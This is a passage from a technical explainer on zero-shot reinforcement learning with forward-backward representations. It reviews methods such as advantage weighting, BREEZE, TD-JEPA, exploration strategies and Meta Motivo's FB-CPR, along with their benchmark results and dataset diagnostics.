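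This drawback was smaller on benchmarks than the example suggests. Zheng and colleagues compared methods on ten domains covering simulated bodies, a robot arm, mazes and object manipulation, two of them with images as input. One-step FB beat the standard method on eight and lost on two, the walker and a maze with teleporters. They report the average improvement in zero-shot performance as 24% in their abstract and as a factor of 1.4 over the standard method in their results. The factor of 1.4 matches the mean of the ten ratios in their results table, but much of that gain comes from the quadruped, whose score rose from 246 to 645, and the robot arm, whose score rose from 10 to 22. The mean gain on the other eight domains is about 18%.

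Zheng and colleagues reimplemented every method with shared settings where possible, and their standard agent scored 400 on the walker. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) tuned each method, added a network that encodes the state first, and reported a score of 811 for its standard agent. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but one-step FB has not yet been shown to beat a well-tuned standard agent. Its main advantage for now is that it is simpler and more predictable to train.

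### Keeping the actor close to the data

The actor is trained to choose actions with a high F·z, but F is least reliable for actions that the dataset doesn't contain. If F·z is too high for one of these actions, the actor learns to choose it, and the target then includes the inflated value. Because training is offline, no new experience corrects the error. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning has the same problem, and *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* adapts a standard remedy from that field.

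With advantage weighting, the actor imitates actions from the dataset instead of searching freely, and it gives more weight to actions that are better than the policy's average for the task z. The weight is exp(A/β), where the advantage A is F(s,a,z)·z minus its average over the policy's own actions. A smaller β makes the imitation more selective. Each transition gets a random z, so the same recorded action can have a high weight for one task and a low weight for another. To act, the agent samples several actions from the actor and takes the one with the highest F·z.

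The effect of advantage weighting depends on the data. One dataset pooled the experience of conventional agents while they learned a few tasks for each body. With this dataset, advantage weighting raised the humanoid's average score on those tasks from 6.5 to 597 out of a possible 1,000, and the quadruped's from 433 to 809. With data from undirected exploration, it lowered the walker's score from 682 to 542, probably because such data contain little behavior worth imitating.

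With advantage weighting and the auto-regressive features described next, the agent scored a total of 720 on nine standard locomotion datasets, compared with 201 for the plain method. Two strong offline methods that trained on each task's reward scored 693 and 753. The agent's score is good given that it never saw the reward during training, but the datasets mostly come from agents attempting the test task, and imitating the best tenth of the trajectories already scores 666.

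### Auto-regressive features

The standard method describes every task with the same d features, which blurs rewards that depend on fine detail. Auto-regressive features make the description progressively more specific. The agent splits B and z into blocks and computes the first block of z as usual, z₁ = E[r(s)B₁(s)]. The features in the next block can depend on z₁, so z₂ = E[r(s)B₂(s,z₁)], and so on. If z₁ indicates that the reward is in the top left corner of a room, B₂ can use all of its features to distinguish positions in that corner.

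With two blocks, this scheme can approximate any continuous mapping from rewards to task vectors, whereas the standard mapping is always linear. The optimality theorem still holds. But because B depends on z, all the transitions in a batch have to share one task vector, which makes training noisier and slower. The agent also can no longer use F(s,a,z)·z_r to evaluate policies for other tasks, since the product is only valid for the policy for r.

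The gains were smaller than the theory might suggest. On the robot arm, which has to reach precise positions, four blocks raised the score from 72 to 83 at 128 dimensions, and eight blocks gave no improvement. At 256 dimensions, the score dropped to 50 without blocks but stayed at 83 with four. Walking bodies gained slightly on tasks that did not contribute to the dataset, and the humanoid didn't gain at all. The paper infers that the number of rewards the agent can express was probably not the main limit in these environments, and suggests limited exploration in the data as one alternative.

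### Training on tasks that the body can perform

A random task vector usually represents a reward that no behavior affects much. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that this wastes most of the actor's training. They summarize each policy by the discounted sum of features along its path, so that its return on task z is the inner product of this sum with z. Let Σ be the covariance of these sums across policies. For a fixed task, the variance of returns across policies is zᵀΣz, and the average over random z of length 1 is

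$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[z^\top \Sigma z\right]=\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$$

A body can move in only a limited number of ways, so extra dimensions add less and less to the trace of Σ, and the average variance tends to zero as d grows. When d is large, good and bad policies earn almost the same return on a typical training task.

To fix this, they take task vectors from the data. They cut 10,000 random pieces from the recorded trajectories, add up the discounted features along each piece and scale the result to length 1. They then fit a mixture of Gaussians to these vectors and draw training tasks from the mixture. About 20 components are enough. Drawing directly from the recorded pieces also helped, but less. Using whole trajectories hurt performance on the walker and the quadruped, because a whole trajectory mixes several behaviors, and a quadruped that has fallen over spends most of it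 lying on the ground.

Across three bodies and several ways of learning features, the method improved zero-shot scores by 20% on average. It was better in 13 of 15 comparisons and about equal in the other two. The clearest result was that scores stayed fairly stable up to 1,000 dimensions with task vectors from the data. With random task vectors, scores often fell quickly beyond 100 dimensions, and the walker and cheetah nearly failed at 750 and 1,000.

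These experiments support the method better than the formula does. The factor 1/d comes from giving z length 1, but Touati and colleagues use length √d, which cancels it exactly. Any errors in F also grow with the length of z, so the useful signal may still get lost, but the formula doesn't establish this. Bendib and colleagues compare against purely random task vectors, while the published forward-backward procedure already takes half of its task vectors from real states. Someone who follows the published procedure should therefore probably expect a smaller gain.

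In their forward-backward experiments, they also froze the features after training F and B, then trained a new actor and critic from scratch. This easily copied change slightly improved performance, probably because the features stayed fixed while the policy was learning. Unlike one-step FB, it keeps the full policy improvement.

### TD-JEPA

Images make training harder, because the networks also have to learn what in the picture matters. TD-JEPA, the method of Bagatella and colleagues, has separate encoders for two jobs. The state encoder φ extracts what the agent needs to control its body, and the task encoder ψ plays the role of B. A predictor T plays the role of F. It takes φ(s), the action and z, and predicts the discounted sum of ψ over the states that the policy will visit:

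$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|T(\phi(s),a,z)-\bar\psi(s_1)-\gamma\,\bar T(\bar\phi(s_1),a_1,z)\right\|^2\right]$$

Here a₁ is the action that the policy for z takes in s₁. A mirrored loss trains ψ to predict future values of φ, and the actor maximizes T·z. Unlike the forward-backward loss, this one doesn't compare each transition with unrelated states.

Without those comparisons, the networks could reduce the loss to zero by outputting zero everywhere. Bagatella and colleagues proved for a simplified linear version that this can't happen if the predictors learn much faster than the encoders, because the covariance of each encoder then stays at its starting value. In practice they also add the same covariance loss as the standard method. Under further assumptions, the updates match those that fit the successor measure directly. One is that every transition is as likely as its reverse, which is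 false when a robot falls.

They tested the method on 65 tasks. The locomotion scores below are returns out of 1,000 and include results for a point mass in a maze. The goal-reaching scores are success rates on maze and object-manipulation tasks.

| Tasks | Input | Forward-backward | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | Body state | 648 | 661 |
| Locomotion | Images | 456 | 629 |
| Goal-reaching | Body and object state | 39% | 38% |
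| Goal-reaching | Images | 40% | 41% |

The large gain is in locomotion from images. A simpler method that learns its features by predicting where the data-collecting policy goes scored 582 there, so most of the gain seems to come from predicting encoded states, and less of it from modeling the agent's own policies. These averages give little reason to switch to TD-JEPA for a robot with joint sensors. On one maze with exploratory data, where both methods received the body state as input, the standard method reached 52% of goals and TD-JEPA reached 20%.

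### Signs that training has failed

A falling loss is weak evidence that training has succeeded. In Touati and colleagues' experiments, the losses for basic features fell smoothly with every method they tried, including those that later performed badly. Learning F and the policies was the difficult part.

Feature collapse is easy to detect. Touati and colleagues measure the share of eigenvalues of E[BBᵀ] above 0.0001. In the maze, forward-backward features scored 100%, while several alternatives that failed at the tasks scored between 15% and 38%. Those alternatives had kept little more than the agent's x and y position, which is enough to describe the state but not to represent a reward for reaching a point. A score of 100% doesn't prove that the features are useful, since the covariance loss can inflate irrelevant ones. Two-dimensional plots of the features are even less reliable, since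 they showed a recognizable map of the maze for some of the failing methods but not for one of the best.

An agent can also have varied features but few behaviors if the actor ignores most of z. A builder can detect this by running the policies for several tasks and scoring every policy on every task's reward. Each policy should do best, or nearly so, on its own task. If all the policies earn similar scores on each task, they have probably collapsed into one. A finer check uses the covariance that Bendib and colleagues calculate from recorded trajectories. If the same calculation on the agent's own runs gives a much smaller spread than the data, the agent has lost behaviors it could have learned.

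A sign of overestimation is that F·z_r predicts a much higher return than the agent earns. In the experiments of *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, the plain method overestimated returns, and advantage weighting corrected this. The paper also recommends training several variants and comparing them on a few validation tasks, since the best algorithm depends on the dataset.

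Each variant needs several training runs with different random seeds, because an average can hide a complete failure. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent with eight auto-regressive blocks averaged 788 on a spinning task over five runs, with a standard deviation of 391. Four runs near 984 and one near 6 would give those numbers. The same agent's walking and running scores also fit this pattern.

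## Choosing and collecting the training data

An agent trained on recorded transitions can't learn what an action does if that action never appears in the data. Coverage, the range of states and behaviors in the data, therefore limits which tasks the agent can do well. Gaps in coverage also cause mistakes in states that are in the data, because the agent tends to overvalue actions it has never seen.

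### How a missing action spoils a familiar state

In the three-state environment, suppose the reward is 0 in A, −3 in B and 1 in C. The dataset contains both actions in A but only moving on in B. Staying in B is worth −6, but no transition in the dataset shows this, so F could predict any value. If it predicts 8, the actor chooses to stay in B, and the training target for moving on from A becomes −3 + 0.5 × 8 = 1. Staying in A is worth 0, so the agent leaves A, stays in B and earns −6. A prediction that was too low would have done no harm here, because the actor would have chosen to move on from B.

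In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) demonstrated the problem in a simulated maze. They deleted every action that pushed left from a set of exploratory data, then tested whether an agent trained on the rest could reach two goals from the upper left corner. The remaining data contained enough information to reach both goals, but after a million training steps the standard agent reached neither. They also found that predicted values rose as maze datasets became smaller and less varied, even though the agents' actual returns were low.

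### Conservative variants

Their remedy comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method for single tasks that lowers the predicted value of unfamiliar actions. The value-conservative variant of the forward-backward method adds this penalty to the main loss, along with a term that keeps μ spread out:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu,\,z}\left[F(s,a,z)\cdot z\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D,\,z}\left[F(s,a,z)\cdot z\right]\right)$$

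Here D is the dataset and μ is a distribution that favors actions with high predicted values. For every task vector z, training lowers the average predicted value of those actions and raises the average for recorded ones. Fixed weights made performance fragile, so the weight α stays near zero while the gap between the two averages is small and grows when the gap exceeds a set budget.

The measure-conservative variant replaces the z outside F with B(s′), so it lowers the predicted visits to future states instead of the predicted value. Lowering predicted visits is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as Jeen and colleagues assume. If some states carry a penalty, an unfamiliar action will look safe because its predicted visits to those states are low.

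They tested the measure-conservative and value-conservative agents on 17 tasks with a walker, a quadruped, a maze and a robot arm. Three programs had collected the data: one sought out states it predicted badly, one learned a set of distinct skills, and one acted at random. Cutting each dataset to 100,000 transitions reduced the standard agent's score from 256 to 99 out of 1,000. On these smaller datasets, the measure-conservative agent scored 136 and the value-conservative agent 148. The gain was largest on data from the program that sought out states it predicted badly, where the value-conservative agent scored 2.5 times as high as the standard one. Nearly every method did badly on the small random-action datasets.

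Jeen and colleagues suspected that the measure-conservative variant did worse because it takes its penalty tasks partly from states in the data, and a small dataset contains few states. A third variant that took all its penalty tasks from the data scored only 108, which supports their explanation.

The value-conservative agent also scored 20% more than CQL agents trained on each task's own reward, but its score of 148 out of 1,000 was still poor. CQL was clearly better on narrower datasets, which came from agents learning a single walking or running task. On these, the standard forward-backward agent reached about 10% of CQL's score, and the value-conservative one reached roughly two thirds. The conservative variants took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, compared with 4 for the standard method.

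### BREEZE

A later method, BREEZE, avoids evaluating unfamiliar actions. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, first examined the predictions of trained walker agents. F·B estimates how often a policy visits a state relative to how often that state appears in the data. This ratio can't be negative, but many of the standard agent's predictions were negative and many others were enormous. The measure-conservative penalty only partly corrected this, and making the original networks larger didn't improve scores.

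BREEZE adds a network V(s,z) that estimates the best value among recorded actions. Its loss weights underestimates 99 times as heavily as overestimates, which pushes V towards the top of the values in the data. V then replaces the value of the policy's own next action in the auxiliary loss on F·z.

The policy learns through the advantage weighting from *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models*, with V as the baseline. Unlike in the earlier version, the policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. It can represent several good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, whereas a simple bell curve would put the most weight between them. As before, the agent samples several actions and takes the best one.

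BREEZE also changes the networks for F and B. F uses attention, which adjusts each part of an input based on the other parts, to combine information about the action and the task. B is a small transformer, a network built from attention layers.

The experiments covered four data collectors and three bodies: the walker, the quadruped and the robot arm. The following results show each method's average score across the twelve combinations.

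| Method | Full datasets | 100,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard forward-backward | 366 | 193 |
| Value-conservative | 341 | 211 |
| Measure-conservative | 368 | 198 |
| BREEZE | 442 | 311 |

BREEZE beat the standard method in all twelve comparisons on full datasets and in eleven of twelve on small ones. The conservative variants did much worse than in the 2023 experiments. The value-conservative agent gained only 9% on small datasets and scored below the standard agent in ten of twelve cases on full ones. The two studies used different data collectors and tasks, but the conservative penalty no longer looks like an improvement without drawbacks.

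When Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues replaced the diffusion policy with a simpler one, the quadruped's score on one dataset fell from 725 to 530, and the arm's score on another fell from 132 to 45. The walker gained 14 points on one dataset and lost 50 on the other. Going back to the original networks lowered scores by between 4 and 50 points. The main drawback of the diffusion policy is that it selects actions more slowly, which seems easiest to justify for the quadruped and the arm.

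Both studies report scores from the training checkpoint that did best on the test tasks. A builder who doesn't know the future tasks can't choose a checkpoint this way and should expect somewhat lower scores.

Changing how the features are learned may also help. The method in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) learns features by predicting how encoded states change. Unlike learning F and B, this doesn't require guessing what a policy would do outside the data. Combined with a penalty for straying from recorded actions, these features gave higher returns than other feature-learning methods on narrow locomotion datasets.

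### Exploring where the agent is uncertain

All of these methods are limited to the data they are given. An agent that can act during training can instead collect the data it lacks. The simplest way is to follow policies for random task vectors, but many of those policies lead the agent to the same few places.

Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, choose task vectors by the agent's own uncertainty. The agent trains K copies of F with a single shared B. Separate copies of B would spoil the comparison, since two copies could then disagree only because F and B had rotated together. The uncertainty about a policy's value is the variance across copies:

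$$\mathrm{Var}\left[Q^{\pi_z}(s,a)\right]=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\left(F_k(s,a,z)-\bar F(s,a,z)\right)\cdot z\right)^2$$

Here F̄ is the average of the copies. Every 100 steps, the agent samples many task vectors and follows the policy whose value estimates differ most across the copies. On 15 tasks with five simulated bodies, this agent needed less data than one that explored with random task vectors, and its final scores were similar or better. The advantage was small for the cheetah, where exploring with random task vectors already worked well. Exploring with random actions was much worse than exploring with random task vectors. The method can still miss a gap if all the copies have the same error there.

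Another option is to train a separate policy just for exploration. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) does this in mazes and multi-room environments, where its policy reached every part with fewer samples than other methods. The finished policy still covers the environment, so it can collect fresh data later. But the method is meant for fine-tuning agents on each new task, so it is unclear how well a forward-backward agent would learn from its data.

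### Maximum entropy exploration on a quadruped

Legged robots are a harder case because most random behavior ends in falling or shuffling. The humanoid controllers Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero use recorded human motion to guide exploration, but no comparably large collection exists for four-legged robots. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained a forward-backward agent for the Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, without external data.

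With random task vectors, the simulated robot kept collecting data mostly at low speeds, and its learned policies made it drag its feet. Hu and colleagues tried to fix the gait by adding a second critic, Q_reg, which penalizes sliding feet, abrupt changes of action and high joint accelerations. The robot dragged its feet less but explored less well, probably because it could avoid all these penalties by standing still.

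Their method, FB-MEBE, keeps the gait critic and changes how the agent explores. It tries to maximize the entropy of the behaviors reached so far, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The agent fits a density model q to the states in its experience, then picks past states as goals with weights

$$w(s)\propto\left(q(s)+\epsilon\right)^{-\beta}$$

and follows the policies for z = B(s). In the main experiments β is 2. If we ignore the small constant ε, a recorded state whose speed is 100 times rarer than another's gets 10,000 times the weight. There are 100 times fewer such states to pick from, so the agent chooses the rare speed 100 times as often overall. As it masters rare speeds they become common, and still rarer ones take their place. A fifth of the task vectors remain random.

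The actor maximizes F·z + 20 Q_reg. The density model uses only forward and sideways velocity for walking tasks, and only the direction of gravity relative to the body for posture tasks. During walking practice, the agent also excludes states in which the body tilts by more than 21.5 degrees, since a fall can produce high speeds unrelated to walking.

In simulation, FB-MEBE had the highest average score of the forward-backward variants on 17 velocity tasks, and its advantage was clearest at high speeds. Increasing β from 0 raised both entropy and reward. On posture tasks, FB-MEBE did better at large tilt angles but worse at small ones, and learning was faster when past states were picked without favoring rare ones. A builder who mostly needs ordinary postures therefore has little reason to favor rare ones.

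The policies then ran on the real robot without further training. In simulation, Hu and colleagues had varied the friction, masses and joint positions and added noise to the sensor readings, so that the agent would tolerate differences between the simulator and the hardware. An operator used a joystick to set the desired speed, turning rate, tilt and height. The reward used to select the policy was the product of one term for each of these settings. The robot walked forward with its body pitched at 15 degrees and turned with its body at a height of 0.32 meters. Hu and colleagues describe the motion as stable and natural but give no hardware scores, so the experiment shows that transfer is possible but not how much performance is lost.

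Choosing which variables to explore reintroduces some knowledge of the tasks. An agent that explores velocities will not necessarily discover unusual postures. Exploring the full state in the same way would be harder, because density models become less accurate as the number of dimensions grows.

### When sensors show only part of the state

Even a varied dataset can mislead the agent if it leaves out information the agent needs. Jeen's thesis on zero-shot reinforcement learning treats incomplete observation as a separate constraint from data quality. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) distinguishes two resulting errors. If F and the policy receive unreliable observations, the agent misidentifies its state. If B receives them, the agent computes the wrong task vector, so even a perfect policy network would pursue the wrong task.

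The experiments tested two faults: noise added to every reading, and dropouts that replaced the whole observation with zeros 20% of the time. To handle them, F, B and the policy each use a recurrent network that summarizes the last 32 observations and actions. The table compares this agent with the standard agent, an agent that receives the last four observations and actions together, and a standard agent that sees the true state.

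| Body and fault | Standard | Last four steps | Memory | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, noise | 155 | 522 | 711 | 729 |
| Quadruped, dropouts | 117 | 345 | 673 | 729 |
| Walker, noise | 339 | 427 | 434 | 637 |
| Walker, dropouts | 76 | 519 | 511 | 637 |
| Cheetah, noise | 213 | 116 | 150 | 474 |
| Cheetah, dropouts | 182 | 109 | 173 | 474 |

Memory restored almost all of the quadruped's performance and some of the walker's, but it didn't help the cheetah. It also raised training time from about 6 hours to 20. More modern memory networks, including transformers, did worse, and training collapsed when both F and B used them. All these agents learned from highly exploratory data, so it is unclear how well memory works when the data also has poor coverage.

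### When the environment changes

An environment's dynamics can change after training, for example if a robot carries a heavier load or someone moves a wall. If the dataset mixes several such conditions and the observations don't reveal which one applies, the standard agent learns one average prediction for all of them. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* with rooms whose doors move between episodes. Because the best action in a given position depends on where the door is, a policy based on the average prediction can be wrong in every room.

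Belief-FB trains a transformer to summarize a set of transitions as a vector h that describes the current dynamics. Only F receives h as an extra input. Before its first task in a new environment, the agent explores at random for one episode, without rewards, to compute h. Rotation-FB extends this method by drawing each training task vector from a region around h, so that different dynamics use different parts of the task space.

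The table gives scores in training environments, followed by scores in new ones. The "label" agent receives the exact identity of each training environment.

| What changes | Standard | Label | Belief-FB | Rotation-FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze layout | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.92 / 0.08 | 0.76 / 0.45 | 0.88 / 0.55 |
| Wind direction | 390 / 250 | 780 / 50 | 680 / 550 | 740 / 640 |
| Friction | 0.40 / 0.20 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

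The label agent did best in familiar environments but failed almost completely in new ones, because a label carries no information about how environments resemble each other. Belief-FB improved quickly as training environments were added, up to about 25, and improved little after that. It did poorly when its exploratory recording was shorter than an episode.

Changed dynamics don't always do this much damage. Jeen and colleagues trained agents on bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal mass and damping. At normal values, the standard walker and cheetah agents matched agents trained on those values, but the standard quadruped agent scored 551, compared with 729 for the one trained on them. At double the normal values, outside the training range, the standard quadruped agent scored 333 and the one with memory scored 704. A change in mass probably leaves the best action roughly the same, so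 averaging does less harm than it does when a door moves.

### Inspecting a dataset before training

A builder can find many of these gaps before training F and B. The first three checks below need only the data, and the last two need a small network that predicts the next observation.

| What to inspect | Warning sign | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the variables that rewards will use, such as speed or height | The range ends before the values a task needs | Good scores on moderate tasks, poor ones on extreme tasks |
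| Actions recorded in similar states | Nearly all are the same | Predicted returns far above those the agent earns |
| Rewards of a few example tasks, computed on the data | Almost no state earns any | A task vector near zero, or one that depends on a handful of states |
| Predictions with and without earlier observations | Earlier observations help a lot | Confusion between states that look alike |
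| Predictions tested on a different recording session | Errors rise sharply | A policy averaged over incompatible dynamics |

Histograms of single variables can hide gaps. A dataset may include high speeds and sharp turns but no sharp turns at high speed, so the builder should also check the combinations that tasks will require. The recorded transitions must also connect the states that a task moves between, such as lying down and standing.

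Jeen and colleagues found no unambiguous measure of dataset quality, so they ranked their datasets by how well a conventional offline agent learned from them. A builder can train the same kind of agent on two or three example rewards. If it succeeds and the zero-shot agent fails, as happened on the narrow walking and running data, the data contain a usable behavior, and advantage weighting or BREEZE are worth trying. If both fail, collecting more varied data is more likely to help. The conventional agent's failure doesn't prove that the data are inadequate, though, because the value-conservative agent sometimes beat it on the same small datasets.

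## Meta Motivo, a simulated humanoid trained with human motion data

Meta Motivo (Meta, 2024) controls a simulated humanoid. It learns from recordings of people moving and from its own experience. After training, it accepts a reward, a target pose or a motion to copy. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) call its training method FB-CPR, for "forward-backward representations with conditional policy regularization", in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*.

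### Why plain forward-backward training fails on this body

The simulated body has 24 rigid parts, and its joints have realistic ranges and torque limits. The agent's state is a list of 358 numbers: 70 for the body's pose, 144 for the rotations of its parts and 144 for their velocities. Thirty times a second, the agent outputs 69 numbers that set target angles for the joints, and a simple controller converts these into torques.

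Tirinzoni and colleagues tried the plain forward-backward method on this humanoid with the same settings as FB-CPR, letting the agent collect its own data. The agent's average return across 45 rewards was 24 out of a possible 300, compared with 250 for agents each trained on a single reward. It reached none of the target poses and copied none of the motions successfully. It learned roughly how to stand up but couldn't stay standing.

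The plain agent explores only by adding random noise to its actions. Each action has 69 numbers that must be coordinated, so noise almost never makes the humanoid take a step, and the agent rarely collects data on what walking leads to.

Most of what a simulated humanoid can do is useless, so better exploration alone wouldn't solve the problem. A forward-backward agent that represents policies in a few hundred dimensions must leave most of them out, and its loss doesn't favor walking over twitching on the floor.

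Tirinzoni and colleagues tested METRA, a method that trains an agent to make its behaviors as different from each other as possible. The agent did well on that objective by lying on the floor in many different positions. It moved around only when the researchers narrowed the objective to the velocity of the pelvis, which again requires the designer to know which variables matter.

### Turning motion clips into task vectors

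The recordings come from AMASS, a large collection of motion-capture data. Tirinzoni and colleagues removed motions that involve objects, such as stepping onto boxes, and kept 8,902 clips (about 29 hours) for training and 990 (about 3 hours) for testing. Some clips show a few seconds of walking, while others show minutes of dancing or housework.

The clips contain only positions and orientations, from which the program estimates velocities. They don't record actions, so the agent can't imitate what the person's muscles did. Some clips contain errors, such as flickering joints or an arm passing through the body, that make an exact copy physically impossible.

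FB-CPR first gives each clip τ a task vector, the average of B over the clip's n states:

$$z_\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B(s_i)$$

The program then scales this vector to length √d. The formula is one of Pirotta and colleagues' imitation methods. It follows from the usual formula for rewards because, if each state's reward is its share of the clip divided by its share of the data, the reward-weighted average of B over the data equals the average of B over the clip. During training, the program uses segments of eight states, about a quarter of a second of movement.

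The policy for this task vector won't necessarily reproduce the clip. In the three-state environment with one-hot vectors, suppose a clip spends three steps in B and one in C. Its average vector is (0, 3/4, 1/4), which is the task vector for a reward of 2.25 in B and 0.75 in C. Staying in B is worth 4.5 and moving on is worth 1.5, so the best policy stays in B forever, even though the clip spends a step in C.

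### The discriminator and the new actor loss

To pull the policies towards the clips, FB-CPR trains a discriminator D(s, z), a network that receives a state and a task vector. It estimates the probability that the pair came from a clip and its task vector, as opposed to a run of the agent's own policy for z. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(D)=-\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\,s\in\tau}\left[\log D(s,z_\tau)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{z,\,s\sim\pi_z}\left[\log\left(1-D(s,z)\right)\right]$$

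Let p_M(s, z) be the frequency of a pair in the clips and p_π(s, z) its frequency in the agent's runs. The best possible discriminator outputs p_M/(p_M + p_π), so its output also gives the ratio of the two frequencies:

$$r_D(s,z)=\log\frac{D(s,z)}{1-D(s,z)}\approx\log\frac{p_M(s,z)}{p_\pi(s,z)}$$

FB-CPR uses this number as a reward. If a pair is three times as common in the clips as in the agent's runs, D is 3/4 and the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If it is three times as common in the agent's runs, the reward is −1.1. In the three-state example, an agent that never visits C would get a large reward for going there. Maximizing the discounted sum of these rewards reduces the KL divergence between the agent's behavior and the clips. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

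A critic Q_D learns to predict this discounted sum in the same way as an ordinary Q-function. The actor then maximizes the sum of the usual forward-backward value and the critic's prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{z,\,s,\,a\sim\pi_z(s)}\left[F(s,a,z)\cdot z+\alpha\,Q_D(s,a,z)\right]$$

The weight α is 0.01. The code also multiplies it by the average size of F·z, so the balance between the two terms doesn't shift as the values grow.

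The added term breaks the second forward-backward condition, which requires each policy to maximize F·z alone. F and B can still describe where the policies go, but the optimality theorem no longer applies. Even with perfect training, the agent may give up some reward to move more like the people in the clips. Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that a theoretical understanding of the method is still lacking.

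Earlier methods used discriminators in similar ways. The closest, ASE, uses one that takes only the state as input, so it can push the agent towards states that appear somewhere in the clips but can't link a task vector to a particular clip. CALM makes this link but trains a separate network to encode the clips. FB-CPR encodes them with B, so the same vector can represent a clip, a reward and a pose.

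### Practicing on clips, visited states and random tasks

During training, 60% of the task vectors come from clips, which makes the agent practice human movements and gives the discriminator difficult examples. Another 20% are B(s) for states the agent has visited, and the last 20% point in random directions. A random vector usually lies far from the task vectors of all the clips, so the discriminator has no positive examples near it and has to extrapolate to guide the agent on such tasks.

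Fifty copies of the simulator run in parallel. After every 500 steps of new experience, the networks take 50 gradient steps. An episode lasts 300 steps, or 10 seconds, and the agent switches to a new task vector halfway through. One episode in five starts with the body in a random falling position, and the others start from a frame of a training clip.

Every million steps, the agent tries to copy all the training clips. The program groups the clips by the agent's error and gives each group the same chance of supplying the next starting frame. Once the agent copies most clips well, the difficult ones form small groups, so each of them is chosen more often. Training takes 30 million steps, or about 278 hours of simulated movement.

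| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Dimension d | 256 |
| Discount factor γ | 0.98 |
| Gradient steps | 3 million |
| Learning rate for F, the actor and the critic | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate for B and the discriminator | 0.00001 |
| Stored transitions | latest 5 million |
| Batch size | 1,024 |

### The benchmark

Facebook Research's *HumEnv* contains the simulated body, configurable rewards and code for scoring agents on three kinds of task. Tirinzoni and colleagues used it to evaluate the following:

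- **Rewards.** There are 45, for behaviors such as walking in a given direction, raising an arm, spinning, crawling and lying down. Each step earns between 0 and 1, so the most an agent can earn in an episode is 300.
- **Poses.** There are 50, chosen by hand, 38 from training clips and 12 from test clips. The agent succeeds if it comes close enough to the pose at any moment. A separate proximity score measures how near it stays over the whole episode.
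- **Motions.** The agent starts in the first state of a clip and must stay close to the recording at every step. Since a copy that runs slightly late would fail, the benchmark also measures earth mover's distance, which compares the states in the two motions without requiring exact timing.

To maximize a reward, the agent computes its task vector from 100,000 stored states, giving extra weight to those with the highest reward. This weighting worked better than the standard method. To follow a motion clip, the agent computes a new task vector at every step from the clip's next eight states.

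The reference scores come from agents that were each trained on a single task. TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was trained from scratch on each reward and each pose. Two imitation algorithms, Goal-GAIL and PHC, were trained on each motion separately. The base model's scores are averages over five training runs, while TD3's are the best of five, so the comparison slightly favors TD3.

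### How close Meta Motivo comes to directly trained agents

The table gives normalized scores for the base model and for a larger one with 288 million parameters.

| Measure | Reference | Base model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on rewards | TD3 | 61% | 72% |
| Proximity to poses | TD3 | 69% | 84% |
| Poses reached | TD3 | 48% | 67% |
| Earth mover's distance on test motions | Goal-GAIL | 80% | 96% |
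| Test motions copied to the end | PHC | 88% | 89% |

Tirinzoni and colleagues summarize the base model's performance as 73.4% of the reference. That figure matches the plain average of seven scores, four of which measure motion copying on the training and test clips. Counting rewards, poses and motions equally lowers the base model's average to 68% and the large model's from 85% to 80%. Someone who mainly wants to specify tasks with rewards can expect closer to 61% from the base model or 72% from the large one.

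Even these averages hide large differences between rewards. The next table shows the base model's normalized scores by type of task.

| Type of task | Number of rewards | Average | Worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 89% | 79% to 100% |
| Walking and running | 8 | 87% | 75% to 102% |
| Sitting, lying, crouching and splits | 6 | 71% | 42% to 84% |
| Moving with the body low | 4 | 67% | 23% to 86% |
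| Raising the arms | 9 | 57% | 28% to 102% |
| Crawling | 8 | 48% | 5% to 132% |
| Spinning | 6 | 40% | 1% to 80% |
| Jumping | 1 | 38% | |
| Handstand | 1 | 16% | |

The agent can get into a crawling position but barely crawls. It earned between 70% and 132% of TD3's return on the four crawling tasks that only require holding the position, and 8% or less on the four that require moving at speed. TD3 is not a perfect reference, because even its best run was far from optimal on the task where the agent scored 132%.

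Raising the arms is a good test of how precisely the agent can represent a reward. A "low" hand must be below 0.8 meters, a "high" hand above 1.8 meters, and a "medium" hand between 1.4 and 1.6 meters. The agent averaged 82% on the four tasks without a medium hand and 37% on the five with one. TD3 had no such difficulty. The learned features may blur a reward that depends on a narrow band of heights, or people in the clips may rarely hold a hand at that height. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

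Task inference also ignores the penalty that most of these rewards place on large control inputs, because B receives only the state. The agent has to rely on the influence of the motion clips to avoid jerky movements.

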